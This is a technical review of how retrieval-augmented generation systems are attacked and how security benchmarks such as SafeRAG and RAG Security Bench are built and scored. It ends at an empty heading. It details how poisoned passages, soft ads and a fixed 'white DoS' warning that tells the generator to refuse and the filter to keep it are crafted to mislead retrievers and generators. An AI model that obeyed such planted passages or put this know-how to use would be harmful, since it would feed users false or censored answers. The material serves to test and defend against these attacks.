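# Benchmarking the Security of Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Attack Datasets and Component-Level Measurement

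## How retrieval-augmented generation is attacked and what a security benchmark measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents fetched from an external collection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits Facebook's AI research group with introducing it in 2020. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, and it sometimes fills the gaps with plausible falsehoods. With RAG, an operator can correct or add information by editing the collection, without retraining the model. Search products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use RAG, as do many internal company tools. But anyone who can plant or alter a document in the collection may also change the answers other people receive, without accessing the model or altering their questions.

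A security benchmark for RAG measures that risk under stated conditions. Its builder chooses an attacker, plants texts that such an attacker could have written, runs a set of queries through the system and scores the results. The scores depend heavily on these choices, so interpreting them largely means working out what the builder chose.

### The path of one query

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the operator builds a knowledge base. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When the query arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too, compares it with every passage's vector (usually by cosine similarity or dot product) and returns the *k* best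 matches, called the top-k. Some systems first reorder the candidates with a reranker, a slower and more precise model, before cutting the list to *k*. A filter may then remove passages that don't help support an answer, or compress the passages into a summary. The generator, a language model, reads an instruction, the query and the remaining passages, and writes the answer.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, a security benchmark built from Chinese news articles, write this path as one composite mapping. Without the subscripts it is:

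r = G(i, q, F(q, R(q, C)))

The formula reads from the inside out. *C* is the knowledge base and *q* is the query. The retriever *R* returns R(q, C), a ranked list of *k* passages. The filter *F* takes the query and that list and passes on at most *k* passages. In a system without a filter, *F* returns the list unchanged. The operator's fixed instruction to the model is *i*, for instance to answer only from the documents supplied. The generator *G* joins *i*, *q* and the remaining passages into a single prompt and produces the response *r*.

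The knowledge base is the innermost term in the formula, and every later component works on what *R* returns. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage. Real software has the same gap. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a common library for vector search, does not represent document ownership or write permission. The surrounding system has to supply both.

### Two conditions for an attack passage

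Zou and colleagues were the first to describe systematically how to exploit this. Their attacker picks a target query and a target answer *a*, here "Tim Cook", and adds a set *P* of attack passages to the knowledge base. The attacker wants to maximise the share of target queries for which the response is *a*. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each passage *p* from this objective.

The retrieval condition is that *p* appears in R(q, C ∪ P), the top-k list drawn from the enlarged knowledge base. The generation condition is that the generator returns *a* when *p* is the only passage in its context. The rationale for the second is that a passage that produces *a* on its own is likely to do so alongside other passages. Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, which is a little strong for the generation condition, since a passage that fails alone could still contribute to producing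 *a* when combined with others. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee success, because the generator may not return *a* if its context also includes a golden passage (a legitimate one that supports the correct answer).

The conditions conflict, because a copy of the question is as similar to the query as a text can be but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. The first gives a plausible false account. The attacker drafts it with their own language model, tests it by asking the question with only that draft as context, and redrafts it if the test fails. This took between one and three attempts on average, depending on the dataset. The second part is meant to raise the similarity score. When the attacker cannot inspect the retriever, this part is just the target query.

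Their baselines show what happens when one condition fails. They used Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question-answering dataset, with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five attack passages for each of 100 target queries, retrieved the top five passages per query and used Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target queries on which the attacker's goal is met, measured here by checking whether the target answer appeared as a string anywhere in the response. The full attack had an ASR of 97%. Bare copies of the question filled every retrieved slot but had an ASR of 3%. Random-looking text optimised only for the retriever filled 99% of the slots and had an ASR of 1%. Text optimised only for the language model never entered the top five and had an ASR of 2%. The false account without its retrieval part filled 48% of the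 slots and had an ASR of 69%. On another dataset, HotpotQA, it filled 99% of the slots and had an ASR of 100%, so a fluent text on the right subject is sometimes retrieved without the retrieval part.

The 97% ASR mostly measures whether an attacker can keep genuine evidence from reaching the generator. With five attack passages and five slots, the full attack supplied 96% of everything the generator read, so the model seldom had genuine evidence to weigh against the false account. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attack on NQ with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as generator and measured an ASR of only 62%, although the retriever returned attack passages just as readily. They think the change of language model probably caused the difference. However, they also used different target queries and had GPT-4o-mini label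 the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched strings.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) turns the two conditions into yes-or-no indicators, recording for each query whether the attack document ranked in the top k and whether the answer expresses the attacker's claim. With both indicators, a tester can distinguish a retriever that excluded the passage from a generator that received it but did not repeat the claim. The original two conditions do not cover the effect of a filter, since *F* may drop the attack passage or omit the false claim from its summary.

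### Choosing the attacker

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two benchmarks that both report on "poisoning" may assume very different attackers.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by goal, using the classical triad of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system return something the attacker chose, such as a false answer. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer a legitimate query. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected content from the knowledge base. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories, including a separate one for biased treatment of demographic groups. The goal has to be specified first because it determines what counts as success. If the system replies that it does not know who runs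 OpenAI, the attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted a refusal, but not if the attacker wanted it to answer "Tim Cook".

How much the attacker knows about the queries is the assumption that most needs scrutiny. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact wording, even in the setting they call black-box. Chen and colleagues sort a dozen earlier attack methods by whether they need the exact query, only its topic, or neither. They call the exact-query case an "oracle assumption" that rarely holds in practice. In their own test, the attacker works from invented queries, and they score the attack on the datasets' original user queries, which played no part in building it. Their objection is fair for long or unusual questions, but it is probably weaker for a short factual question that thousands of people type in nearly the same words.

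Attackers also differ in how much they know about the retriever. A white-box attacker can read its parameters and tune a passage against them, while a black-box attacker cannot. Between the two, some attacks assume that the attacker can query the retriever and see its scores or vectors. Zou and colleagues defend testing the white-box case because many systems use public retrievers (NVIDIA's ChatRTX ships with one by default) and because, by Kerckhoffs' principle, security should not depend on keeping the design secret. *TriShieldRAG* treats white-box access as giving an upper bound on attack success. This holds for the best possible attack, but not necessarily for the attacks a benchmark runs. On HotpotQA, the white-box version of Zou and colleagues' attack had a 94% success rate, measured by string matching, and the black-box version had 99%. They suspect that tuning the text token by token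 slightly damaged its meaning, and that repeating the question helps to persuade the generator.

Most poisoning work assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the generator. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker does not use the victim's language model, prompts or outputs, or the identity of its embedding model, but does know the target queries and answers and tests drafts on a stand-in model. The paper therefore describes the setting as black-box towards the victim's components, "not as knowledge-free". Because the label "black-box" alone does not show whether the attacker knows the queries, a benchmark should report this separately.

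In most poisoning benchmarks, the attacker can add passages but cannot delete existing ones or alter the user's query. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add passages by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a malicious website, or having an insider in the company. They cite an earlier estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Benchmarks rarely test whether the attacker can add a passage in the first place, and *ToxicRAG* treats whether a given deployment grants write access as outside the scope of its evaluation. An ASR therefore measures how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has added a document.

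The poison budget, the number of attack passages per target query, means little unless compared with *k*, the number of passages the system retrieves. Five passages are a tiny share of a knowledge base of 2.7 million, but they can fill a top-five list. *TriShieldRAG* identifies two thresholds. More than k/2 attack passages can form a majority of what the generator reads, and *k* of them can fill the window. For a top-five system, these thresholds are three and five passages. Once attack passages form a majority, two of that paper's three layers of defence can fail. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one passage per query, as *ToxicRAG* does. Chen and colleagues allow only one document for all the queries that users might ask about its subject.

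Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed list of queries, which the attacker knows beforehand, from attacks on an open family of queries, such as every future question about a certain company. A tester can score a fixed list one query at a time, but for an open family the tester has to sample queries that the attacker never saw and report an aggregate, such as how often the system refuses to answer questions that mention the company.

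### The main attack families

Zhang and colleagues formally define three families of attack, all of which add passages to *C*. In targeted poisoning, the attacker has a list of queries and a chosen answer for each, and maximises the share of queries on which the response equals that answer. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is the same, except that the attacker wants a refusal instead of a chosen answer. In a trigger-based DoS attack, the attacker has no fixed list and instead maximises the expected refusal rate over the distribution of all queries that contain a trigger string, such as "OpenAI".

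Researchers disagree about how realistic triggers are. Chen and colleagues object that the attacker must get the trigger into another person's query, which is seldom possible in an open system. Zhang and colleagues rule out tampering with queries but still include trigger attacks, because a trigger can be a word that users type anyway. The objection therefore applies mainly to rare or artificial triggers. Trigger attacks also vary widely in how often they succeed. On NQ, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the system had refused, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 99% for AgentPoison and 0% for Phantom.

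Indirect prompt injection places an instruction in a retrieved passage, whereas ordinary poisoning places a false claim there. The injection works if the generator follows the instruction instead of treating it as material to read. The goal can be a false answer, a refusal, a leak or an unwanted action. Because the mechanisms differ, the two attacks can perform very differently on the same system. Zou and colleagues found injected instructions less effective than false claims on NQ, at 62% against 97%. Zhang and colleagues used a different generator and scoring method and found the reverse, with 94% for injected instructions and 62% for false claims, so neither ranking is a fixed property of the attacks.

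In an extraction attack, the attacker chooses *q* and studies *r* without planting anything in the database. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes the leakage attacker, who has query access but no control over the database, from the poisoning attacker, who corrupts it. Some extraction attacks target a known item, for example to find out whether a particular document is in the collection, while others try to recover as much of the collection as possible. The attacker in *Connect the Dots* (2026) behaves as a normal user, sees only final answers, with no similarity scores or document identifiers, and knows at most a rough topic for the collection. Such an attacker is limited by a query budget, so the effort of an attack is measured by the number of questions asked.

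| Family | Goal | What the attacker controls | Queries affected | Unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | A chosen false answer | Passages in the knowledge base | A known list | Passages per query |
| DoS | Refusal or no answer | Passages in the knowledge base | A known list | Passages per query |
| Trigger-based DoS | Refusal | Passages in the knowledge base | Any query containing the trigger | Passages per trigger |
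| Indirect prompt injection | Any of the three goals, or an unwanted action | Instructions inside retrieved content | A known list or an open family | Passages or documents |
| Extraction | Disclosure | The attacker's own queries | None of other users' queries | Queries asked |

### Natural noise and the limits of accuracy

Researchers were testing RAG systems on bad passages before they built security benchmarks. RGB, a 2024 benchmark by Jiawei Chen and colleagues, divides the passages retrieved for a query into those that contain the correct answer and those that are merely related to it, and uses the related ones as noise. Nobody wrote this noise to produce a particular answer or adjusted it to the retriever. Liang and colleagues argue that simple filters already deal with much of it, so they designed four attack types meant to get past the retriever, the filter and the generator. A noise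 test samples the bad passages a system is likely to encounter by chance, so a good score on it is weak evidence that the system can resist an attacker who searches for a passage that works.

Zhang and colleagues kept only target queries for which the system did not give the attacker's answer before any passages were planted. If that answer appears after planting, the planted passages are the obvious explanation. A noise benchmark doesn't need this check because it has no target answer.

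Accuracy alone does not show how many of a system's failures are the result the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 65% in two different situations. The first is BadRAG, a trigger-based DoS attack, on NQ. The ASR was 35%, so every query the system failed to answer correctly ended in the refusal the attacker wanted. The second is the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues on a version of NQ to which Zhang and colleagues had added more passages with correct answers. The ASR was 11%, so at least 24% of the responses were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. An operator would want to know that something besides the attacker's intended result is going wrong in the second case. Accuracy is still worth reporting next to the ASR, since a system that refuses every query would defeat every attempt to plant a false answer but would be useless.

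### What each record must contain

Liang and colleagues publish a data format that groups items by type of attack and gives each item three fields: the question, the golden passages and the attack passages. This is enough for a tester to rebuild the inputs, but not to interpret a result or repeat it on another system.

| Part of the record | In the OpenAI example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
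| Query | The exact wording, and whether the attacker knew it | Retrieval depends on wording |
| Correct answer | Sam Altman | Separates a wrong answer from the attacker's answer |
| Attacker's goal | The system states that Tim Cook is the CEO | Decides whether a refusal counts for or against the attack |
| Golden passages | The passages that name Altman | Shows whether the attack displaced the evidence or overcame it |
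| Attack passages | Their text, number, origin and point of insertion | Fixes the poison budget and lets others check the texts |
| System settings | Knowledge base, embedding model, similarity measure, *k*, filter, generator version and instruction | A change in any of these can move the score |
| Outputs | The ranked list, what the filter passed on, and the full answer | Allows a separate check at each component |

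The outputs should come from two runs, one with the attack passages and one without. In Zou and colleagues' NQ experiment, the system answered only 70% of the target queries correctly without an attack, so a tester who skipped the clean run would attribute the errors on the other 30% to the attack. Xu and colleagues propose reporting the overall results on a short card that lists the attacker's goal, access and budget, the assumptions behind the test, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, the loss of usefulness and the added delay, and the statistical uncertainty.

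## Writing attack texts for each type of failure

SafeRAG is a useful benchmark to work through because Liang and colleagues describe nearly every step of how they wrote its attack texts. They released it in January 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Each of its four attack types is an updated version of one that they thought RAG components already stopped.

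Their evidence that the older attacks fail comes from other papers, since they did not run those attacks on the components they tested. The claim is too strong in general, because Zou and colleagues' false accounts still succeeded on most target queries when Zhang and colleagues retested them. It is more convincing for systems with a filter, which can easily recognise some of the older texts as unhelpful.

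### From news articles to 100 questions

Liang and colleagues collected articles published between 16 August and 28 September 2024 in the politics, finance, technology, culture and military sections of news.cn, the website of China's state news agency Xinhua. People then picked out segments of more than eight consecutive sentences that stayed on one topic and could support a "what", "why" or "how" question.

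DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, then received each segment with its headline, wrote one question, and extracted eight sentences from the segment as golden passages. The prompt required a question that needs several passages for a full answer and forbade invented evidence. This produced 110 questions, each with its passages. Annotators discarded a question if it was not of the required type or if any of its passages was unrelated to it, which left 100.

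Questions whose answers have several parts can reveal partial damage. One SafeRAG question asks why the renminbi had risen against the US dollar since late August. Its golden passages give several reasons, so an attack can suppress some of them and leave an answer that is true but incomplete. A question like "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" can't reveal this kind of damage because it has one answer, which the system gets right or wrong.

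Each of the five subject areas has 19 to 21 questions. The question types are less balanced, with 51 "what", 35 "how" and 14 "why" questions. Culture has only one "why" question, so the set cannot show whether a system handles "why" questions about cultural news worse than other questions.

All four attack types start from these 100 questions, but the records differ in what they put in front of the system.

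| Attack type | Golden passages in the record | Attack passages | Who writes the attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver noise | All eight | Eight | DeepSeek, with annotators selecting |
| Inter-context conflict | Two, including the original of the edited passage | One | An annotator |
| Soft ad | Two, without the original of the edited passage | One | An annotator |
| White DoS | All eight | One | A fixed template |

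### Silver noise

The noise in earlier tests such as RGB does nothing to support an answer, so a simple filter can remove it. Silver noise is meant to get past the filter by being partly useful. Each passage contains one true part of the answer, and the harm comes from repetition. In SafeRAG's default setting, three of the six retrieved passages are silver noise, so half of what the generator reads may make the same point while other parts of the answer are missing.

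The construction has four steps. First, a language model splits the golden passages into propositions, the smallest statements that still make sense on their own. The model is prompted to break up compound sentences, move any description of a person or organisation into a separate statement, and replace pronouns with full names. For the renminbi question, this step turned eight golden passages into 18 propositions.

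Second, software turns the question and each proposition into vectors, **q** and **p**, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The proposition with the highest value becomes the basis of the attack, because a retriever is likely to rank texts built from it near the top. In the renminbi example, the noise is a restatement of the claim that a falling US Dollar Index helped the currency.

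Third, DeepSeek writes ten sentences around that proposition, each adding a small fact. Fourth, annotators keep eight that agree in meaning without being redundant. The passages have to repeat one fact so that they don't broaden the answer, but their wording has to differ enough that a basic duplicate check doesn't remove them. The paper's data format and sample record both still show ten passages, so anyone using the dataset should count them before calculating a poison budget.

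A weakness of this procedure is that it doesn't check the additional facts against the article. In the renminbi record, the golden passage states that the falling index "supported" the currency's rise, but one generated sentence makes the stronger claim that the index directly caused it. Another golden passage gives a different main driver. When an item mixes repetition with mild falsehood like this, a tester cannot tell which of them changed the answer.

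Silver noise may also not test security at all. Liang and colleagues' filter prompt told the model to keep any passage that partially supports an answer, so a filter that lets silver noise through has followed its instructions. Several news sites repeating the same agency report could produce a similar list of retrieved passages without an attacker. The task is still worth running, but it measures how well a system handles redundant evidence as much as how well it resists attack.

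### Inter-context conflict

Most earlier conflict tests gave the model a document that contradicted something it had learned in training. An adaptive retriever, which determines for each query whether to fetch documents, can bypass these tests. If the model can answer from its training, the system skips retrieval and the false document never reaches the generator. Liang and colleagues therefore made two retrieved passages contradict each other on topics the model is unlikely to have learned about. The system then has to retrieve documents, and the generator has little learned information for judging which passage is correct.

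An annotator does this work by hand, choosing the golden passage that would be easiest to turn into a contradiction. The edit should be as small as possible, but the annotator may rewrite the passage where that makes the conflict more convincing. The annotator must leave the key facts, which tie the passage to the question, unchanged.

The third rule is the easiest to break. In an invented example, the question is "What did Ellenford council decide about the town library in March 2024?" The golden passage is "In March 2024, Ellenford council voted to keep the town library open until 8 pm on weekdays."

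| Edited passage | Result |
|---|---|
| "In March 2024, Ellenford council voted to keep the town library open until 6 pm on weekdays." | Valid. Both passages describe the same decision and cannot both be true. |
| "In March 2019, Ellenford council voted to keep the town library open until 6 pm on weekdays." | Invalid. The passage now describes an earlier decision and is irrelevant to the question. Both passages could be true. |
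| "In March 2024, Ellenford council voted, after a two-hour debate, to keep the town library open until 8 pm on weekdays." | Invalid. The passage adds a detail but contradicts nothing. |

A system that ignores the second edit and answers "8 pm" has done nothing impressive, but the benchmark would still count this as resisting an attack. The second edit looks like a stronger attack than the first only because it changes more.

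SafeRAG's own sample record seems to contain this mistake. The golden passage gives market forecasts for the Federal Reserve's September meeting, with a 61% chance of a small interest-rate cut and a 39% chance of a larger one. The conflict passage changes these to 69% and 31%, which still correctly add up to 100%, but it also refers to the December meeting, in both the Chinese text and the English translation. Read literally, the two passages concern different meetings and could both be accurate. The error may exist only in the printed example, but it shows that professional annotators with a written rule still need someone to check their edits.

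Whether a small edit is harder to detect depends on the model. *ECon* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) built pairs of conflicting passages and measured how well different models recognised the conflict. One test altered a passage to support another answer but left its other details alone, which is close to SafeRAG's first rule. GPT-4 scored 79.6% at detecting the conflict between the altered passage and its original, against 68.5% for conflicting passages written separately. AlignScore-base, a smaller model built to check factual consistency, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 61.4% on the altered pairs and 84.0% on the separately written ones. SafeRAG's conflict records include the original next to the edited version, the arrangement on which GPT-4 scored higher. To test conflicts thoroughly, a benchmark should also pair the edited passage with a golden passage that states the original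 fact in different words.

### Soft ads

For toxicity, Liang and colleagues were concerned that advanced generators already recognise abusive content, including indirect forms such as sarcasm and discriminatory metaphor. They therefore used soft ads, which are inoffensive promotions worked into real news passages. A filter may keep such a passage because it still helps to answer the question. The main target is the generator, which may copy the promotion into its answer along with the facts.

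An annotator chooses a suitable golden passage, invents the promotional content and inserts it in one of two ways. Direct insertion adds a short mention without changing the rest of the sentence. In the printed example, the mention credits a market forecast to a named financial service. Indirect insertion rewrites the passage so that a respected institution appears to support the product. In the example of this method, the original passage said that the Chinese government had set up 13 national and 125 regional medical centres. The annotator replaced this with a claim that the government supported an online health platform.

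The written guide instructs annotators to read the passage, choose a method, match the ad to the tone of the text, insert it and check that the result reads naturally. It does not require them to check that the edited passage still contains the fact that made it useful, and in the medical example that fact is missing.

The two methods do different kinds of harm. Direct insertion gives a product some exposure but may leave the rest of the answer correct. Indirect insertion in that example deletes a fact and invents an official endorsement, which could mislead a reader about something important. A new benchmark should label the insertion method and report a success rate for each, because a single rate for soft ads hides this difference.

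A soft-ad record leaves out the original of the edited passage and adds two other golden passages, so the altered text may be the only source for its part of the answer. If it is, the generator can cover that part only by taking the fact from a sentence with an advertisement in it. This reasonably models an attacker who controls the only article on a subject, but it makes the attack harder to resist than it would be if other outlets had reported the same fact.

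"Toxicity" is also a misleading name for this task. A generator that repeats a soft ad has failed to recognise covert promotion, and the result does not show whether it would repeat hateful or abusive text.

### White DoS

Earlier DoS attacks planted refusal statements. Phantom, for example, added a short apology for not knowing the answer, and *Machine Against the RAG* used a model to write passages that would lead to a refusal. According to Liang and colleagues, a filter often removes such statements because they don't help answer the question, and a generator given them along with real evidence tends to follow the evidence.

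White DoS uses a false warning to present refusal as a safety precaution. The warning repeats the target query so that the retriever will rank it highly. It tells the generator that the other retrieved passages are badly distorted and that refusing is therefore the safe response. It also demands that the filter keep the warning. Software inserts each question into a fixed template, and the published procedure has no manual step for this task.

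This is an indirect prompt injection with a DoS goal, so its success depends partly on whether the filter can follow instructions. Both filters in SafeRAG's tests are language models with a written prompt, and such models may follow an instruction in a passage. A small classifier that only scores relevance cannot follow instructions, so the part of the warning addressed to the filter would not work on it.

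Because the 100 items use one template, they test a single attack on 100 questions. An operator could bring the score to zero by blocking the template's fixed wording, yet be no safer against a differently worded warning. A better set would contain several independently written warnings, with at least one withheld until the final test.

The warning is also out of place in a collection of news. In their review of 135 works, Xu and colleagues found that attacks on the document collection tend to be fluent and to fit their surroundings, while many later defences rely on poisoned text looking unusual. SafeRAG's conflicts and soft ads are fluent and blend in. Its DoS text looks more unusual, so a system could block it and still miss a refusal attack written in the style of a news report.

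### Written by hand or by a model

Liang and colleagues wrote the conflicts by hand because they think language models often alter a key fact when told to create a false version of a passage. The result is irrelevant or invented, as in the Ellenford example with the wrong year. They employed annotators with a background in journalism. Their reason for avoiding language models is plausible, but they give no error rate for handwritten or model-generated texts and do not report how often two annotators agreed that an attack text was valid.

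A study by Cheng and colleagues gives some idea of how reliable generated conflicts are. They had the open model Llama 3 70B invent alternative answers to existing questions and write a supporting passage for each. Every passage had to pass two automatic checks. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another had to classify the intended answer as following from the question and passage, and a language model had to reach that answer from the passage. Three annotators examined 200 of the resulting pairs, and their majority verdict agreed with 92% of the automatic labels. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.71.

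*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar figure with a simpler method. It prompted GPT-4o to insert conflicts into questions from NQ, and people checked 100 of the 500 items. The insertion had worked in 91% of those checked, with a kappa of 0.83.

So roughly one in ten generated conflicts is wrong. These errors lower the measured ASR, because an invalid attack usually fails and is counted as if the system had resisted it. If 9% of the items are invalid and never succeed, a measured ASR of 60% corresponds to about 66% on the valid items.

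Annotators could also prevent many of the errors. Cheng and colleagues found that most wrong labels came from ambiguous questions. For example, "Who was the president of the United States?" has many correct answers depending on the date, so two passages can name different people without disagreeing. Adding a date to the question would prevent this, and would also help with conflicts written by hand.

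Generated text has a second drawback that is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues warn that their inserted conflicts may differ from natural ones in distribution and may carry traces of the insertion process, so they base their main conclusions on other datasets. In their tests, a conflict detector had an F1 score of 88.7% on the generated set and 83.4% on a set of naturally ambiguous questions. F1 combines the share of conflicts the detector found with the share of its alarms that were right. The datasets differ in other respects, but a defence tested only on generated conflicts could look better than it is.

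Attackers can also automate the writing, so a security benchmark should include machine-generated texts alongside careful human edits, labelled by origin. In the usual method, as Mu and colleagues summarise it, a program scores each draft on how highly it ranks, how close the resulting answer comes to the attacker's aim, how naturally the draft reads and how far it has moved from the original meaning. The program then revises the draft and repeats the process until the attack works and looks inconspicuous.

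The sensible compromise for most teams is to generate drafts with a model, apply the two automatic checks of Cheng and colleagues, and have people read every draft that passes. Reading a passage against a rule should take much less time than writing one. Writing passages by hand is still worth the effort for soft ads, where the hard part is making the promotion fit the text, and for languages the available models write poorly.

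Whichever method a team chooses, it should watch how many tasks it gives to one model, because a model might handle text in its own style unusually well or badly. In SafeRAG, DeepSeek wrote the questions and the silver noise, served as the default generator and marked the multiple-choice tests used for scoring. Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with passages from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a model had no significant advantage in detecting conflicts it had generated itself, but this may not hold for other tasks.

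### Size, age and selection

The SafeRAG repository describes the size of about 100 items per task as a deliberate choice that keeps testing cheap, and Liang and colleagues argue there that the range of topics makes the assessment comprehensive. A range of topics does not reduce sampling error, however. For *n* questions and a success rate *p*, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

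With 100 questions and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Within one subject area of 20 questions, it is about 22 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 385 questions. Testing two systems on the same questions allows a more precise comparison, but a small gap is still weak evidence that they differ. The two-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on SafeRAG's conflicts, for example, amounts to about two questions. Mu and colleagues also list the small sample and the restriction to Chinese among SafeRAG's limitations.

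A dataset built on news also goes out of date. The conflict task works best when the generator does not know the facts, which was a fair assumption for the models of late 2024. A newer model may well have been trained on the same articles, which would partly turn the task back into the older test, in which a document contradicts what the model has learned. SafeRAG warned in its repository that security datasets lose value over time and promised continuous updates. A copy of the repository page from April 2025 shows the last change in March 2025 and extending the dataset still on the to-do list.

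Selection affects the scores more than either of these. SafeRAG chose its attack types for their ability to get past existing components. Within each type, the builders chose the proposition closest to the question, or the passage that looked easiest to turn into a conflict or an advertisement. Each choice raises the expected success rate, so the design to some extent guaranteed the finding that RAG systems are vulnerable to all of these attacks.

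This is legitimate if the purpose is to find weaknesses, since a real attacker would also choose the easiest passage. But the resulting ASR does not estimate how often an ordinary malicious document succeeds. The practice can also distort comparisons between components. If the builders adjusted a text until it passed one particular filter, that filter will look worse than one that wasn't used in the adjustment, even if the other filter is no safer. Dropping the older attacks also means the benchmark can miss cases where a new system fails against an attack that earlier systems stopped.

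Three changes would make the bias easier to judge. The builder can record how many drafts were written for each item and why the unused ones were dropped. The builder can also develop the texts with one set of components and report scores on another. Finally, the builder can keep a sample of the older attacks in the dataset, along with edits to randomly chosen passages, as a reference point.

### A checklist for a new domain or language

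The following steps keep the parts of SafeRAG's method that work and add the checks it lacks.

1. Choose recent or private source documents and record their dates. Put every question to each generator without any documents, and mark the ones it already answers correctly.
2. Write questions that need several passages, and name the date, place and organisation wherever leaving them out would allow a second correct answer.
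3. For each golden passage, list the key facts that tie it to the question and the facts that supply the answer. In a conflict, annotators may change only the second kind. In a medical collection, the key facts might be the drug and the patient group, with the dose as the fact to change.
4. Give annotators one valid and one invalid example for each rule, written in the language of the benchmark.
5. Have a second person, who has not seen the original, answer the question from the attack passage alone. A conflict passage should lead to the altered answer, and a silver-noise passage to one true part of the full answer. A soft-ad passage should still supply its original fact.
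6. Have that person compare the attack passage with the golden passages and decide whether they could all be true. For a conflict, the answer must be no. For silver noise it must be yes, including any details the model added.
7. Report how often the annotators agreed, the share of items they rejected and the reasons.
8. Remove questions that concern the same event. Compare the attack passages with one another for shared wording as well as similar meaning, and treat all items from one template as a single attack when interpreting the results.
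9. Add harmless edits, such as a paraphrase that changes no facts. A defence that rejects these too is reacting to near-duplicates and has not recognised an attack.
10. Set aside some items before anyone tunes a defence, and keep them unpublished. Split by event, so that passages about one story never appear on both sides, and hold back whole templates as well as individual questions.

The tenth step addresses the risk, acknowledged by Liang and colleagues, that attackers could use a public benchmark to learn how defenders test their systems and design attacks to get around those tests. A public benchmark also lets developers tune a defence to the published texts, intentionally or not.

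Translating an existing set takes less work than writing a new one, but the translation needs the same checks again. In SafeRAG's printed soft-ad example, the Chinese text refers to the Federal Reserve's September meeting and the English translation to the December one. This error does little harm in an advertisement, but it would make the attack invalid in a conflict item. The rule for splitting text into propositions also needs adapting to the language. Replacing pronouns with names is not enough in Chinese or Japanese, where writers often omit the subject, so the splitter has to restore it before a proposition can stand alone.

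## Placing attack passages in a large document collection

SafeRAG uses its own questions, attack texts and selection of golden passages. Most poisoning benchmarks add only the attack to a public question-answering dataset, which already has real questions, known answers and a collection of millions of passages. This takes much less work per question, and the attack passages have to compete for retrieval with a realistic number of other texts.

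The main example is RAG Security Bench (RSB), which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025. It runs 13 attacks on five datasets and two expanded versions of each.

### From a question-answering dataset to a security test

NQ contains real searches from Google, and MS MARCO contains real searches from Bing. Answering HotpotQA's questions requires facts from several passages. Paid workers wrote SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles they read, and BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers. The collections range from 2.7 million passages for NQ to 8.8 million for MS MARCO.

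The five datasets are less varied than they look. Zhang and colleagues built the SQuAD and BoolQ collections by adding roughly 21,000 and 10,000 passages to HotpotQA's, so three of the five tests run on nearly the same 5.2 million Wikipedia texts. NQ also uses Wikipedia, while MS MARCO uses web pages.

The researchers drew 500 questions at random from each dataset as candidate target queries. For targeted poisoning, GPT-4o-mini generated a wrong answer to each question, while the DoS attacks all aimed for the same short "I don't know" response. The researchers then ran the questions through the clean system, dropped any whose response already matched the target, and drew 100 from the rest.

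They did this separately for targeted poisoning, DoS and trigger-based DoS, because adding a trigger to a question often made even the clean system refuse to answer. As a result, the three categories use different questions and have different baseline accuracy. On NQ, the clean system answered 82% of the targeted-poisoning questions correctly and 99% of the DoS questions. The exclusion rule probably explains most of this gap. For DoS, it removes every question the clean system declines to answer. For targeted poisoning, it removes only the questions that the system answers with one particular wrong answer, so questions it gets wrong in other ways remain. A BoolQ question has only one possible wrong answer, so the rule removes every question the system gets wrong, and clean accuracy there was 100%.

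RSB required only that the target answer be wrong. A builder should also require it to be plausible, since a generator may reject an absurd answer even if the attack is good. Plausible answers still differ in difficulty, which matters when comparing attacks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, deal with this by choosing several wrong answers of similar difficulty for each question and rotating them so that every attack gets every answer once.

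Planting the passages is the easy part. Only the new passages need vectors, so the builder can add them to an existing index without processing the other millions again. A few precautions help:

- Put attack documents through the operator's own splitter. It may separate the text that attracts the retriever from the false claim.
- If the system also uses keyword search, update that index too.
- Many vector indexes search approximately, so search for each planted passage by its own text to confirm that the index can return it.
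- Record which query each passage was written for. With attacks on 100 queries in one index, a passage may turn up for the wrong query.
- Keep an untouched copy of the index for the clean run.

### Results on the original collections

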